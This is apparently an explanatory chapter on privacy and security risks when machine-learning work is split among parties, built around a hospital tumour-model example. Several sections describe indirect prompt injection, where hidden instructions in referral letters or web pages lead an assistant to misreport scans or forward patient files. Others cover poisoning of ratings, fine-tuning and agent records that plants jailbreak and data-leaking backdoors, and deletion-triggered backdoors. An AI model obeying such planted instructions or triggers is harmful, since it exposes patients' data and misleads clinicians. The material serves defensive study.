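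To train a model with differential privacy, the developer limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum of the gradients at every step. The limit keeps any single record from moving the parameters far, and the noise hides the small change the record does cause.

Ignoring δ, the formula also implies that no observation can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was in the training data by more than e^ε. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain that the record was included.

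| ε | Highest certainty from even odds | Highest certainty from odds of one in 1,000 | Most members an attack can find at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.2% | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% | 99.97% |

Ilić and colleagues' true-positive rate of 46.7% at a 1% false-positive rate would be impossible at ε = 1, but ε = 8 guarantees almost no protection. Attacks using Feng and Tramèr's altered models came fairly close to the limits that ε sets.

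The guarantee covers one record, and a patient may have several. If the developer counts each of a patient's five scans as a separate record, ε = 1 per scan becomes ε = 5 for the patient, and the limit on certainty rises from 73% to 99.3%.

Strong protection also lowers accuracy. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4% at ε = 8 in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*. They tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images on which ordinary training gets about 95%. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with 1 billion parameters trained at ε = 2, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. For the hospitals, accuracy might fall most on rare tumours, because limiting each gradient and adding noise make it harder to learn from a few unusual scans.

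Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the whole dataset. In a dataset of 15,000 patients, one record changes the share of women by less than 0.01 percentage points, so a model can protect every individual and still reveal the share. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) instead train the finished model to produce a chosen share, such as a public average. This helps only with properties the developer thought to hide. Neither method protects the developer's model from copying.

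### Limits on queries and answers

A developer might avoid the loss of accuracy by returning less information. Withholding token probabilities blocks the attacks described above on fine-tuned models and personal details, at least in their current form. People can still extract books or estimate the make-up of a dataset, because both attacks use only the text of the answers.

Copying a linear model takes more queries when it returns labels instead of scores, but it is still possible. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels, tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half where the label changes, and repeats. Twenty such queries locate the boundary to about one millionth of the original distance. For a model with 100 weights, 100 suitable boundary points are enough to reproduce its labels. That takes about 2,000 queries, compared with 101 when the model returns scores, and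 a paying customer could easily send 2,000.

Query limits have little effect on membership inference, which can work with a single query per record. They are more effective against copying a large model, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily exceed. A laboratory may not need its own accounts if it can buy other people's conversations with the model. Martindale points out that this is much harder to prevent than direct attacks, which may be fairly easy to stop.

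## What users of a hosted model reveal and cannot check

A clinic that uses the tumour model has to send a patient's scan to the host and rely on an answer it cannot check. If the clinic ran the model on its own computers, it would not have to share the scan and would know which model produced the answer. Most of the risks to users therefore come from dividing the pipeline, as Mo and colleagues claim. The main exception is harmful inputs, which can cause a model to give wrong answers wherever it runs.

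### One question and the companies that handle it

Suppose a doctor types a question about a patient into an assistant built into the clinic's record-keeping software. The software company adds its own instructions and forwards the question to a cloud company, which runs a third company's language model. TLS, the encryption used for ordinary secure web traffic, covers each connection separately, so the software company decrypts the question when it arrives and encrypts it again before sending it on.

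| Party | What it can read and keep | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Network operator | The size, timing and destination of messages | Nothing unnoticed, though it can delay or block messages |
| Software company | The question, the patient's details and the answer | The question, the instructions around it, the choice of model and the answer |
| Cloud company | Everything that reaches its machines, including the model | Which model runs, its settings and the answer |
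| Model owner | Whatever the cloud company passes on | The model, before delivering it |

In many services one company owns and runs the model, so it has the access listed in both of the last two rows. A confidential cloud service can prevent the cloud company from reading the clinic's question if the hardware's protections work, but it cannot stop a software company from reading the question before forwarding it. A contract can forbid all of these companies to keep copies, but the clinic cannot check whether the copies have been deleted.

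### What encrypted answers give away

The network operator has the least access, but it can still learn something. TLS hides the words of a message and not their length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Suppose the answer is "No sign of cancer" and the service sends each word in its own message, together with any space before it. The words take up 2, 5, 3 and 7 bytes. If every message also contains a fixed 80 bytes of overhead, an observer sees messages of 82, 85, 83 and 87 bytes and can subtract 80 from each to get the lengths of the words. An attack from 2024 used a language model to turn such lists of lengths back into plausible sentences.

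McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried the easier task of recognising a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one to 28 hosted models 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers on the sizes of the messages and the time between them. They tested the classifiers using 20 versions of the question that were not in the training data.

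McDonald and Bar Or scored the attack by its precision (the share of flagged conversations that really were about the topic), averaged over different levels of recall (the share of conversations about the topic that it flagged). The best classifier scored at least 97% against 17 of the 28 models. Their results show only 13 models above 98%, although the researchers say all 17 were. The lowest score was 71.2%, against a model from Amazon.

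Few real conversations are about money laundering, so the researchers also estimated the results for one such conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models they report a precision of 100% at a recall of 5% to 20%. This is weaker evidence than it looks. For four of those models, precision drops to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%, which is exactly what a single false alarm would cause if each test contained a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,343:

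0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) ≈ 10.5%

A precision of 100% would then mean only that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,300 questions. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 3,000 would achieve that result nearly half the time. If it also had a recall of 20%, only about 6% of its alarms in the imagined traffic would be correct.

McDonald and Bar Or urge caution about these projections, although they consider their results a lower limit on what an attacker could do. The attack improved with more training data. An internet provider could also watch the same customer for months and combine several weak signals about that person.

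They tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which stayed more vulnerable than most other models:

| Defence | What the provider does | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Sends fake messages among the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% |

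Batching worked much better on most of the other models the Microsoft researchers tried, but the attack still scored 91.2% against Claude 3 Haiku, which already sent about six tokens at a time. Packet injection doubles or triples the traffic. The researchers judge that padding probably makes the present attack impractical, even though it lowers the score by less than five points. Their judgment is plausible for rare topics, where a few extra false alarms greatly reduce precision.

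McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft used random padding. Some providers declined to act, and several never replied. The scores for the 28 models date from before these fixes. A user who doesn't mind waiting can also ask for the whole answer at once, which leaves an observer with little more than its total length and the time it took.

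### Timing and shared caches

Total response time can also reveal information, because a model takes longer to write a longer answer. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work that used this to infer which language a hosted model was translating into. Some services speed up generation by guessing several easy tokens ahead, so the pace of an answer depends on how predictable its text is.

Another customer of the same service can exploit a shared cache to guess a user's prompt. When many prompts begin with the same words, the host can save its work on that opening and reuse it to answer the next such prompt faster. An attacker can submit a guess at somebody else's prompt and time the response. Because the cache matches openings, the attacker can guess a piece at a time instead of the whole prompt at once, which would be hopeless. If each of three words has 1,000 possibilities, finding them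 one after another takes at most 3,000 guesses, while finding all three together could take a billion. Caches that match only longer blocks of text make the attack harder.

The remedy is to give every customer a separate cache, which means repeating some work. That would not stop an attacker who monitors a shared graphics processor instead, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues did.

### Calculating with an encrypted question

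Homomorphic encryption would let the clinic hide its question from every party in the table. The host calculates with encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer, which only the clinic can decrypt.

A toy version shows how this is possible. The clinic picks a secret key, here 1,009. To encrypt a digit m, it adds a small random multiple of 10 and a large random multiple of the key:

c = m + 10e + 1,009q

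To decrypt, it divides by 1,009, takes the remainder, and reads off the last digit. The clinic might encrypt 3 and 2 like this:

3 + 10 + 7,063 = 7,076

2 + 20 + 5,045 = 5,067

The host sees only 7,076 and 5,067 and never learns the digits. If it adds the two numbers, it gets 12,143, which leaves a remainder of 35, so the clinic correctly reads 5. If it multiplies them, it gets 35,854,092, which leaves a remainder of 286, so the clinic correctly reads 6.

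The small random multiples of 10 are called noise. They make the scheme hard to break, but they grow with each calculation. The remainders started at 13 and 22 and reached 286 after one multiplication. Multiplying by 7,076 again would bring the remainder to 3,718, which is more than the key, so the clinic would read 1 instead of 8. Real schemes use far larger numbers and can reduce the noise without decrypting anything, but this step is slow. Many support only addition and multiplication, so the designer must approximate operations such as "output zero if the number is negative".

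A language model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token. If each encrypted multiplication took a microsecond and the host did them one at a time, a single token would take almost two hours. Packing thousands of numbers into one encrypted message and spreading the work over many processors shortens this considerably, but computing on encrypted data is still much better suited to a small model that scores a patient's blood tests than to a chat assistant.

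Homomorphic encryption also does not let the clinic check which model the host used. The host could run the wrong model on the encrypted question, and the clinic would decrypt the result without noticing.

### Checking which model answered

A host that charges for a large model can save money by running a smaller or compressed one. *Dropbear* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2022) considers marketplaces where clients pay to query other people's models. Clients can't check a result by repeating the calculation, because owners keep their models secret. Even results from an honest host can vary slightly with the model's version, the type of processor and the software.

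One option is a statistical test. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to some question in a share p = 60% of attempts, and the substitute does so in a share q = 50%. A user who knows the genuine rate, perhaps because the model's weights are public, can ask the question many times and count. To have a 1% chance of accusing an honest host and a 5% chance of missing a dishonest one, the user needs about

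n = ((2.33√(p(1 − p)) + 1.64√(q(1 − q))) / (p − q))²

queries, which comes to roughly 385. If the host sends only a tenth of its traffic to the substitute, the overall rate drops to 59% and the test needs about 38,000 queries. Using many different questions, or the probabilities of whole answers, can make the test more sensitive. But the test can't show whether a difference comes from fraud or from an announced update, and a host that recognises the test questions can send those to the genuine model.

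Dropbear compares several models from independent owners, so it needs no reference model. Each owner runs its model on machines it controls, and the client sends one request to all of them. The system looks for the largest set of answers in which no two differ by more than a threshold. If at most f of the N machines are dishonest, the set must contain at least N − f answers. The client then receives a certificate, with the machines' signatures, showing that they agreed.

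Suppose four models give tumour probabilities of 0.91, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.10, the threshold for agreement is 0.1, and one machine may be dishonest. The first three answers agree, so the client can ignore the fourth. Any two matching answers would include at least one from an honest machine, but they could still mislead. If the honest answers were 0.91, 0.88 and 0.60, a dishonest machine could return 0.61 and create a second matching pair. Requiring three matching answers prevents this, but in this second case the client gets no certified result unless it accepts a larger threshold.

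This method can catch a poisoned model as well as a substituted one, because it checks the answer rather than how it was produced. It misses flaws that most of the models share, as can happen when their owners started from the same backdoored pretrained model. A cheaper model that gives the same answer also passes, which matters little to a patient but matters to a client who paid for the better one.

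Shamis and colleagues report close to 800 requests a second for standard image classifiers, using 32 graphics processors at three sites. Every model in the group has to process every request, so a group of four needs about four times the computing of one model and gives the patient's scan to four model owners. Comparing answers is harder for language models, because two honest models can phrase the same advice in different words.

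A zero-knowledge proof, like those for training, can let a user detect any change of model, even one that affects a single answer. For each request, the host proves that the model with a published fingerprint turns this input into this answer. The user has to know which fingerprint belongs to the right model. The main obstacle is proving time. Liang and colleagues' proofs of test scores, which involve the same kind of calculation, took about two minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. A bank might wait that long for a loan decision, but few people would for each reply in a chat. For a user who trusts the hardware, a TEE's attestation report is an alternative that requires less computation.

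### Inputs that somebody else wrote

The clinic often sends input that it didn't entirely create. Scans may come from another hospital, and an assistant may read referral letters, emails or web pages before answering. Whoever produced this material is a further party, outside the four roles that Mo and colleagues list. If they never contact the service, they have no contract with it and no account it could close, but the model still processes their text or images together with the clinic's own.

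An adversarial example is an input with small, calculated changes that lead the model to a wrong answer. A linear model shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose it adds up 10,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and reports a tumour if the total is above zero. A scan with a score of 1 shows a tumour. An attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is hardly visible, but the changes all push the same way:

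10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

The score falls to −1 and the model outputs "no tumour". Neural networks are not linear, but their response to small changes is often close enough to linear for the same trick to work. The consequences can go beyond a wrong label. Mo and colleagues cite work in which attackers took control of equipment such as wheelchairs and robotic arms by altering the signals from wearable devices that read brain activity.

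Language models have a related weakness, usually called indirect prompt injection. The model receives the doctor's question, the software company's instructions and the retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the documents less authority, but nothing in the calculation strictly separates instructions from other text. A referral letter could contain an instruction in white print to describe the scan as normal, and the model might follow it. If the assistant can also send emails, the instruction could be to forward the patient's file.

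Someone who writes a document that the model reads can do more if an accomplice has already poisoned the model. For example, the writer could include the punctuation trigger from Hu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, though it worked in only 1.8% of single attempts on their largest model. Ordinary hidden instructions require no poisoning, so their success depends on how well the developer has trained the model to ignore them.

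Encryption, attestation and proofs of prediction don't prevent this attack, because the host is correctly running the model on a harmful input. Comparing several models helps only if most of them handle the input correctly, and an adversarial example built for one model often works on others. For an assistant that reads outside documents, it is safer to limit the damage, for instance by letting it read files but not send them, or by having the doctor approve each action.

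### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

A 2026 disagreement between Anthropic and a biologist depended on what happens to a user's text after the user sends it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents a discovery that Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and picked out a system in viruses that infect bacteria. In this system, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA sits beside a long row of repeated sequences. The row resembles CRISPR, the repeats in bacterial DNA that led to a gene-editing tool. As of mid-October, nobody knew what the new system does.

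The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on the same New York Times story, adds that the team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known of the repeats for more than one. It had published none of this. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), which relays a CNN interview, reports that Mestre had also kept drafts of his dissertation in a private Claude account. He called the two results "essentially the same finding".

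Mestre worried that Anthropic had used his team's information to train later models. He did not allege deliberate copying and said he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that human direction and earlier science had guided the search more than the term "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic answered that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. In the technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that the agents' transcripts show Claude reading the DNA and noticing the unusual repeats. This supports Anthropic's account of the search, but a transcript can't show everything the model had learned in training.

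The resemblance between the two results is weak evidence of a leak, because anyone with the right sequences can find the repeats in the viruses' DNA. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Mestre still cannot rule out a leak. He knows what he typed, but he cannot inspect Anthropic's training data or the records of who opened his files.

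The tests available to users cannot settle whether a hosted model was trained on their text. Membership inference on pretraining data is unreliable even with good access to the model, and a host can withhold the token probabilities that most attacks need. A user could plant an invented detail in a private draft and later ask new models about it. If a model repeated the detail, that would be strong evidence of training on the draft, but if it didn't, the model might still have trained on the draft without memorising the detail. An independent auditor with access to the training data and the access records could learn much more than any user.

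Mestre decided to stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). This keeps his future drafts from Anthropic but does not take back those he has already sent.

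## Retraining on feedback and new data

The tumour model goes out of date as clinics buy new scanners and see different patients, so the developer retrains it every few months. Some of the new data comes from the six clinics, which can send back corrected labels for wrong predictions. Chat services similarly collect users' ratings, and companies that build agents collect records of the agents' work. Whoever supplies this data gains some influence over the model that everyone else uses.

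### One clinic's corrections

Suppose the training data contains 40 scans with a certain kind of faint spot, and 30 of them show a tumour. The model gives such spots a tumour probability of about 75%, and the clinics follow up anything above 50%. One clinic then buys a scanner that adds similar spots to its images. Its doctors send back 60 corrections, all correctly labelled "no tumour". After retraining, the data contains 30 tumours among 100 scans with the spot. If the model can't tell the two kinds of spot apart, its probability falls to about 30%. At the other five clinics, which have ordinary scanners, the model now misses tumours it used to find.

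Those five clinics had no reason to send corrections, because the model was right about their patients. Corrections arrive only when somebody notices a mistake, so they are a biased sample even if everyone is honest. A malicious clinic could send the same 60 labels, and the developer could not tell from the labels alone whether the sender was honest. A hospital that trained a model only for itself could make the same error, but it would not harm patients at other institutions. This supports Mo and colleagues' claim about divided pipelines.

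### Poisoned ratings

Language models often learn from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores should predict people's choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model scores one answer 2 points higher than another, the higher-scoring answer should win about 88% of comparisons between them. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

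Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a malicious rater who adds a secret word to some prompts and always picks the more harmful answer. Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the secret word present, the reward model preferred the safer answer only 44% of the time, down from 75%. Getting the final chat model to reliably give harmful answers to prompts with the secret word required poisoning about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100 conversations. The attacker can't write the answers, and honest raters disagree so often that the training method has to tolerate some wrong labels.

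An attacker who can also poison an earlier stage needs to poison fewer of the comparisons used as feedback. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both the example answers used for fine-tuning and the comparisons used afterwards. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning up to 4% of the examples of refusing a harmful request had no effect if DPO on clean comparisons followed. Poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons alone gave a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 1% of the comparisons and 0.5% of the refusal examples gave 100%.

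Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5%, but the two percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a percent of the refusal examples is about 22 texts, so the split attack probably used less poisoned data than the comparison suggests. Poisoning 5% of the RLHF ratings achieved almost nothing alone, but it mostly succeeded in larger models whose refusal examples were also poisoned. Rando and Tramèr had succeeded with 5%, but their earlier fine-tuning data was also poisoned, though they say the attack works without that. The joint effect seems to need a shared trigger, since the two attacks had largely separate effects when their triggers differed.

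A company can vet its paid raters, but it usually knows little about its users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like an ordinary chat user, can only write prompts and rate answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes only the false one. In a simulated test on a 7-billion-parameter model, 200 of 2,000 ratings promoted an invented animal. The model then picked the false claim in 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%.

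The attack was weaker on open questions. When the model was asked to describe the animal in its own words, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers, even with 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings poisoned. Insecure code was easier to promote, appearing in 60% of open-ended programming answers after 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it assert a new fact. They also describe the effects under DPO as comparable, but the rates they report for it are 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers.

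It is unclear whether ordinary feedback dilutes the poison. In one test by Hillel and colleagues, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before. This resembles the pretraining results, where the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. But Rando and Tramèr found that the attack worked less well when the model trained twice on ratings that were 3% poisoned than when it trained once on ratings that were 5% poisoned, which suggests that the share matters.

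### Agents' records of their work

Demonstrations by people are expensive, so companies often let a strong "teacher" agent browse websites or use software tools and train a smaller "student" model to imitate it. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, showed that someone who controls one of those pages or tools can poison the student without access to the training data. They hid an instruction in the page or tool to send the user's details to an outside server. When the teacher followed the instruction, the record of its actions became a training example for the student.

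| | Customer-service tasks with tools | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 200 of about 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%) |
| Tasks with a leak when the instruction appeared, without this training | 17% | 41% |
| The same, after training | 100% | 92% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, before and after training | 23% and 44% | 0.6% and 16% |

The student models were already vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection before training, and the poisoned records made such attacks far more reliable. The attacker still has to expose the trained agent to the instruction, for instance when it returns to the same page. The developer would see that the agent had become much better at its job.

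The best of four detectors flagged 69.3% of the poisoned web records with no false alarms. That would leave about 380, which is more than the 225 that Boisvert and colleagues found to be the smallest number with any effect on web tasks when they inserted poisoned records directly. Inserting 454 gave an attack success rate of 99.1%. On the customer-service records, the best detector flagged only 20.8% of the poisoned records and half of the clean ones.

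On customer-service tasks, direct insertion of 40 poisoned records had no effect, but the attack's success rate jumped from 1% with 80 records to 97% with 100. If the same threshold holds for poisoned tools, a filter that caught 60% of the 200 records would have left 80 and nearly stopped the attack, though an attacker who controls more pages could replace the records removed.

Retraining on clean data did not remove an existing backdoor. After thousands of clean examples, heavily poisoned models still leaked data in more than 90% of tasks with the trigger. Reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks raised the completion rate from 35% to 45% but left the attack success rate at 99.6%. An agent can leak data and still finish its task, so rewarding completion does not discourage leaks.

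### Data that is harmless until mixed

A cautious developer might train a test model on each supplier's data separately and accept only data that produces a well-behaved model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where this check would fail. They instructed an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no words, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model never answered in German after training on 5,000 of these lists. But when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

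The effect also appeared with other kinds of data:

| Poisoned data and its trigger | Behaviour measured with the trigger | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names, "Michael" | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on a test, a prompt asking for it | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
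| Mislabelled digits, a white patch | Other digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The earlier model f = θx + φt, where t is 1 when the trigger is present, shows how this can happen. Suppose it starts with θ = 3 and φ = 0 and trains only on the poisoned record x = 2, t = 1, y = 60. Raising either parameter reduces the error, and gradient descent raises θ twice as fast because x is twice as large as t. Training ends with θ = 24.6 and φ = 10.8, so most of the change is in the task parameter θ. If the training data also includes clean records with x = 2, t = 0 and y = 6, θ has to stay at 3 to fit them, and φ has to rise to 54 to fit the poisoned record. On an unrelated input with the trigger (x = 0, t = 1), the model then outputs 54 instead of 10.8.

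Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model based on the same idea. The share of the behaviour that carries over to unrelated prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while unrelated ones (q = 0) leave it at 3%.

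In the hospital example, one clinic's scans might all carry the same small mark. A test model trained only on that clinic's corrections could look harmless. The honest clinics would then unknowingly complete the attack, because their unmarked scans provide the contrast that turns the mark into a trigger. The combined model therefore has to be tested on scans that carry the mark, but the attacker may be the only one who knows which mark matters.

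The evidence is limited to a digit classifier and two small language models, which Clarke and colleagues trained mostly with LoRA on data they built for the purpose. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. The clean data usually had to match the poison closely, and replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions removed the effect. The 8-billion-parameter model also needed at least about 500 poisoned lists, and the smaller one learned German without any clean data when given 50,000 poisoned lists. The rise in misaligned answers was modest, and they measured it at the point in each run where the rate was highest. They suggest removing features that identify a source before mixing the data, but have not tested this. In medicine, removing those features could also do harm, because knowing which scanner was used would help the model ignore that scanner's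 false spots.

### What two versions reveal

Someone who compares a model from before and after retraining can learn about the data added in between. In the same way, if a hospital reports that 120 of its patients have a tumour, and a week later reports 121, someone who knows that only one new patient joined that week learns her diagnosis, although neither number reveals it alone.

In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) compared the probabilities that a model's old and new versions give to each token of a phrase, and added up the increases. A phrase with a high total probably came from the new data. They trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East. Among all continuations of the word "Turkey", a phrase that occurred only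 six times in those messages had the second-highest total. A search using the new version alone did not find it in the top 10,000.

Deleting data creates the same opening in reverse. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, retrained models from scratch without the deleted records, which is the most thorough method of deletion. Their attacker has access to both versions and picks each next token by the score

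log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new)

where w is above 1. Suppose the old model gives "asthma" a probability of 30% and "healthy" 40%, and the new model gives them 10% and 50%. The old model alone would continue with "healthy". With w = 2, the comparison gives "asthma" a weight of 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 and "healthy" 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, so the attacker picks "asthma", the word that lost probability when the record disappeared.

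On invented medical records, the attack reproduced the missing text exactly in 21% of cases when it used both versions of the model, in 14% when it used only the old version, and never when it used only the new one. Most of the leak therefore comes from the old model, but deletion increases it for anyone who kept a copy of that model or saved its probabilities. Adding ten times as much unrelated data during retraining reduced the leak only slightly.

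According to *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023), an attacker who compares a model's confidence before and after an update can also learn which records in a table were edited and how. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the weights of a public model and its fine-tuned version to select public texts that could stand in for the hidden training data. A news classifier trained on the selected texts reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random texts and 88% for the real data. This method recovers the kind of data the developer used, but not necessarily any actual record.

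Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that returning only a few of the most likely tokens weakened their attack without making the model less useful. Differential privacy also helped, but it reduced accuracy and required more computation, and its privacy budget has to cover all versions of the model together.

### Attacks through deletion requests

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to erase their data. A contributor can use this right to change a model after it has passed its tests. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) describes a contributor who submits marked images with false labels to create a backdoor, along with five times as many marked images with slight noise and correct labels to mask it. On a standard set of small images, the backdoor worked 17.7% of the time with the masking images and 100% without them. After the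 developer releases the model, the contributor asks the developer to delete the masking images, and the backdoor becomes effective again.

Careful deletion does not prevent this, because even a developer that retrains from scratch trains on the poisoned dataset that remains. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a similar attack in which all the labels are correct, so checking them would not reveal it. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), the attacker instead uses the backdoor first and then requests deletion of the records that created it, which makes the attack hard to trace.

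Deletion can also damage knowledge that nobody asked to remove. Companies often avoid full retraining by adjusting the existing parameters until the model no longer seems to contain information about the deleted subject. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, note that a model may store unrelated subjects in overlapping patterns. An attacker who wants to damage answers about a target, such as a brand or a medical concept, looks for an overlapping subject that it is allowed to have removed. The company checks that the requested subject is gone and may not notice that answers about the target have become wrong. Full retraining should avoid most of this damage, because the records about the target stay in the data.

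### Checks before and after an update

Delaying a release gives the developer time to test a new version and to combine many changes into one update. Combining changes also helps protect individual patients. If the hospital's count rises from 120 to 135 in one update, an attacker will find it harder to infer one patient's diagnosis, unless the attacker already knows the other patients' diagnoses. But a masked backdoor becomes active only after a deletion, so the developer has to repeat its tests after deletions as well.

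Testing every version on the same set of scans, labelled by independent experts, would catch the missed tumours in the first example if the set contained enough faint spots, but not most backdoors. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that after DPO with 10% poisoned comparisons, two models followed the trigger in 30% and 7% of tests, while their scores on the standard benchmark improved.

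The developer can also limit how much feedback it accepts from each contributor. If it had accepted only ten of the clinic's 60 corrections, the data would have contained 30 tumours among 50 scans with the spot, and the probability would have stayed at about 60%. But the clinic with the new scanner would have kept getting false alarms. Such limits work when the developer knows its six clinics, but a chat user can get around them by opening many accounts. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of reversed ratings, whoever sent them. These methods are designed for reversed ratings, but the chat users in *LLM Hypnosis* also wrote prompts to produce the answers they wanted to promote.

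If a problem appears after release, the developer can return to an earlier version, provided it kept the old model and a record of which data went into each version. The developer then loses the good corrections made since, and it can't take back copies that users have downloaded. A deletion request may rule out the earlier version, because that version still contains what the model learned from the deleted data.

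## How dividing the work changes the set of attackers

Counting offers a rough test of Mo and colleagues' claim that a divided pipeline has a broad attack surface. The hospital example has 20 parties, so each hospital faces 19 others. Any group of them might cooperate against it, which makes

2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287

possible groups of attackers. A hospital that did everything itself would face none. But this number is a poor measure of danger, because each new party roughly doubles it, even a party with no access to anything. It is more useful to ask which groups can do a particular kind of harm.

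For example, the labelling firm, the developer and the cloud company can each read one hospital's scans alone, and the model supplier could do so by hiding malicious code in its loading program. Of the 524,287 groups, the 491,520 that could read the scans are those containing at least one of these four parties. The other 32,767 consist only of hospitals and clinics, which never receive the scans and could at most infer something about them from the model.

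### When one party is enough

Suppose each party has a 1% chance per year of becoming an attacker, either because somebody breaks into its systems or because it turns malicious. The 1% is only an illustration. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 parties becomes an attacker is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

This figure is right when access to any single party is enough. Poisoning the tumour model comes close to that case because all 20 parties can influence the model, although tests and limits on each contributor may stop some of them.

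An attacker can read one hospital's scans by compromising the hospital or any of the four outside parties. If each party independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If the hospital did all the work alone, the risks of exposure and poisoning would each be 1%. Under these assumptions, dividing the work this way makes poisoning about 18 times as likely and exposure about five times as likely.

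### When several parties have to fail together

Division has the opposite effect if an attacker needs pieces that different parties hold. Suppose three servers store a hospital's scans, each with a 1% chance of compromise. If each server holds a full copy, one break-in is enough, and the chance of that is 3.0%. With secret sharing, the hospital can arrange that any two shares reveal the scans but one reveals nothing. The chance that an attacker gets at least two is

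3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

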